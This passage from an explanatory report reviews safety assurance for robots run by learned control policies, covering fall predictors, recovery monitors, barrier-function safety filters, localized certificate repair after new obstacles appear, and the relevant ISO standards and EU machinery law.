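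Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. This matters because a single unusual value counted as a detection. After the perturbation began, each run contained 36,000 steps, or 120 non-overlapping windows of 300 steps. If a measure's values were normally distributed and independent between windows, it would cross the threshold at least once in 28 percent of undisturbed runs of that length. With four independent measures, at least one would cross it in 73 percent of runs. The actual false alarm rate may be quite different, because the four measures are related and real data need not follow a normal distribution. Without that rate, nobody can tell how many of the detections were due to the perturbations.

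The monitor is also slow. Its median delay before an alarm was 42 windows, which start 50 steps apart, or about 2,100 steps. At fifty decisions a second, that would be 42 seconds, compared with about three minutes when monitoring reward. A monitor this slow could reveal gradual wear, but it could not prevent a fall. Its measures come from the same observations that the policy receives, and none of the eight perturbations was a constant sensor offset, so the test does not show whether it would detect one.

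### Predicting a fall in time

A fall predictor needs to warn early enough for the robot to respond, but earlier warnings bring more false alarms. *SafeFall* (2025), which describes a system that reduces damage when a humanoid falls, reports this trade-off for different ways of training the predictor:

| Stable states wrongly classified as falling | Warning before impact |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.29 seconds |
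| 0.06% | 0.41 seconds |
| 0.16% | 0.70 seconds |
| 4.1% | 1.22 seconds |

These are percentages of individual states. At fifty checks a second, 0.04 percent means one wrong classification every 50 seconds on average. Wrong classifications probably cluster in a few difficult moments, so there would be fewer separate alarms than wrong classifications. An operator still needs to know how many alarms to expect per shift.

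*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) links the warning to a particular backup controller. The monitor estimates whether a separate balancing policy could return the robot to a steady upright position within 3 seconds. If the chance of recovery looks too poor, the balancing policy takes over while it can still succeed. If the monitor only predicted whether the current policy would fall, the switch might come too late for the backup to help.

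Training the monitor requires many examples of near-falls, which are rare in ordinary runs. Feng and colleagues therefore train another policy to push the simulated robot into states where the monitor is uncertain, and run the balancing policy from there to see whether it recovers. During operation, the monitor treats any remaining uncertain states as unrecoverable, which reduces missed falls but causes more unnecessary switches.

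Preventing a failure requires both the monitor and the backup controller to succeed. *Standing Tall* (2025) measures the backup's success with a recovery rate, the share of dangerous runs saved by switching to a recovery controller. The study reports this rate only in simulation, because the same fault is difficult to reproduce repeatedly on hardware. If a monitor catches 90 percent of impending falls in time and the backup saves 80 percent of those, the robot still falls in 28 percent of cases.

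A monitor and a backup controller that share the policy's sensors can fail along with it. If the robot's orientation estimate is wrong by 3 degrees, as ANYmal's sometimes was, the monitor may classify a leaning robot as upright, and the backup may push it further over. A second orientation sensor can reveal that one of the readings is wrong, but not which one. With three sensors, the robot can usually use the two that agree.

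### Filters that correct actions

A safety filter changes a policy's action only when that action would break a safety condition. At every step, it solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose (*CBF-RL*, 2025). The condition often comes from a barrier function, which keeps the system on the safe side of a boundary.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and makes a decision every half second. The filter lets it cover at most half of its remaining margin between decisions. When the robot is 1.2 metres from the wall, the margin is 20 centimetres, so it may drive 10 centimetres before the next decision, which is a speed of 0.2 metres per second. If the policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second, the filter reduces it to 0.2.

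If the distance sensor reads 30 centimetres too far, the filter receives 1.5 metres and permits 0.5 metres per second. Half a second later, the robot is 95 centimetres from the wall and has broken the limit, although the filter's calculation was correct. If the bias persists, the robot can creep to within 70 centimetres. An engineer who knows the largest possible sensor error can subtract it from every reading, but a large allowance may keep the robot out of narrow aisles.

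Filters also use computing time at every step. *CBF-RL* applies the filter during training, together with a reward for safe behaviour, so that a humanoid learns to climb stairs safely without one during operation. This saves computation but removes a separate protective layer, so the safety claim again depends on the policy.

### Repairing a proof after deployment

Monitors and filters may not be enough when the surroundings change permanently, for example when someone puts up a new shelf. The old safety certificate no longer covers the building, and recomputing everything can take hours. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, repair only the part of the certificate near the new obstacle:

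1. The program draws a box around the obstacle with some space to spare, and keeps the old policy and certificate outside it.
2. Inside the box, it reuses an earlier certificate network and adjusts only the last layer. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.
3. If no solution exists, it also adjusts the policy inside the box, and if that fails, it retrains both there.
4. It checks that the robot can cross the boundary of the box in either direction without losing the safety guarantee.

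The researchers tested this on four small simulated systems, adding five obstacles to each, and restored the guarantee every time. In one system, the first repair took 68 seconds and the next two took about 14 seconds each. For a pendulum, the first repair took more than 15 minutes. Complete retraining usually failed to finish within two hours. Where retraining succeeded, the repair method was 17.3 times faster on average, but there were only three such cases, with speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times.

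Lv and colleagues also compared the method with shielding, which checks and corrects actions during every run. In one system with three new obstacles, shielding intervened 1,354 times over 200 runs, and 97 percent of the runs succeeded. The repaired system succeeded in all 200. But the method relies on the robot's perception to locate the obstacle correctly first. If a scanner misses a table's thin legs, no repair begins, and a filter that uses the same scanner will not help either. The robot also has to stop or stay away from the obstacle until the repair is complete.

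### What standards and law ask for

An international standard already covers machines like the warehouse robot. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* cites ISO 3691-4:2023, which applies to driverless industrial trucks and lists autonomous mobile robots as an example. According to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, these robots mainly stay safe by monitoring their distance from people and stopping when someone gets too close. A manufacturer can build this function conventionally and test it without knowing how the policy works.

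Robots that balance fit existing standards less well. When BSI, the British standards body, described the need for a new standard, it noted that ISO 3691-4 excludes them. ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard (revised in 2025), did not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 did not cover industrial settings.

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. It covers industrial robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, says in *Built for the Real World* that it is helping to write the standard. ISO's public description of the draft lists the robots and hazards it covers, but does not mention neural networks or how many successful trials would be enough evidence.

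The EU Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023 to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned parts out of safety functions. The regulation sets no failure rate or number of trials that would make a neural network acceptable. It is also less clear how this requirement applies to a policy that keeps a heavy robot from falling on someone, especially if the policy's weights no longer change after training.

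### Assuring the policy or the layer around it

Many engineers would assure only the protective layer. This layer can be simple enough to verify, and the evidence for it remains largely valid when the policy is retrained. Assuring only this layer also avoids the three million trials without a failure needed to show that a policy fails at most once in a million trips. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, from a vendor of such systems, advocates strictly separating a predictable safety loop from the AI that controls the robot. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that a conventional backup can reduce how much a team has to prove about the learned component.

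The policy itself needs assurance partly because the safety layer protects only against hazards its designers foresaw and cannot make the robot complete its deliveries. The policy also determines how often the layer has to act and in what situations. If retraining makes the policy ten times as likely to drive at people, an emergency stop that still fails once in 1,000 activations will allow ten times as many collisions.

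Stopping a balancing robot may itself be dangerous, because a humanoid that loses power can fall over. The POSITRON paper therefore adds the area a falling robot could hit to the required safety distance. This works if people can stay far enough away, but Tech Briefs reports the objection that humanoids are useful because they touch things, which a rule of always keeping clear would prevent.

Feng and colleagues' design combines elements of both approaches. A fixed balancing policy and its monitor protect the robot while other policies carry out tasks, so the team can concentrate its proofs and trials on the fixed part. If that part is also learned, it needs its own assurance. Retraining a task policy does not change the balancing policy, but the balancing policy may then have to take over from positions that were rare in the earlier trials.
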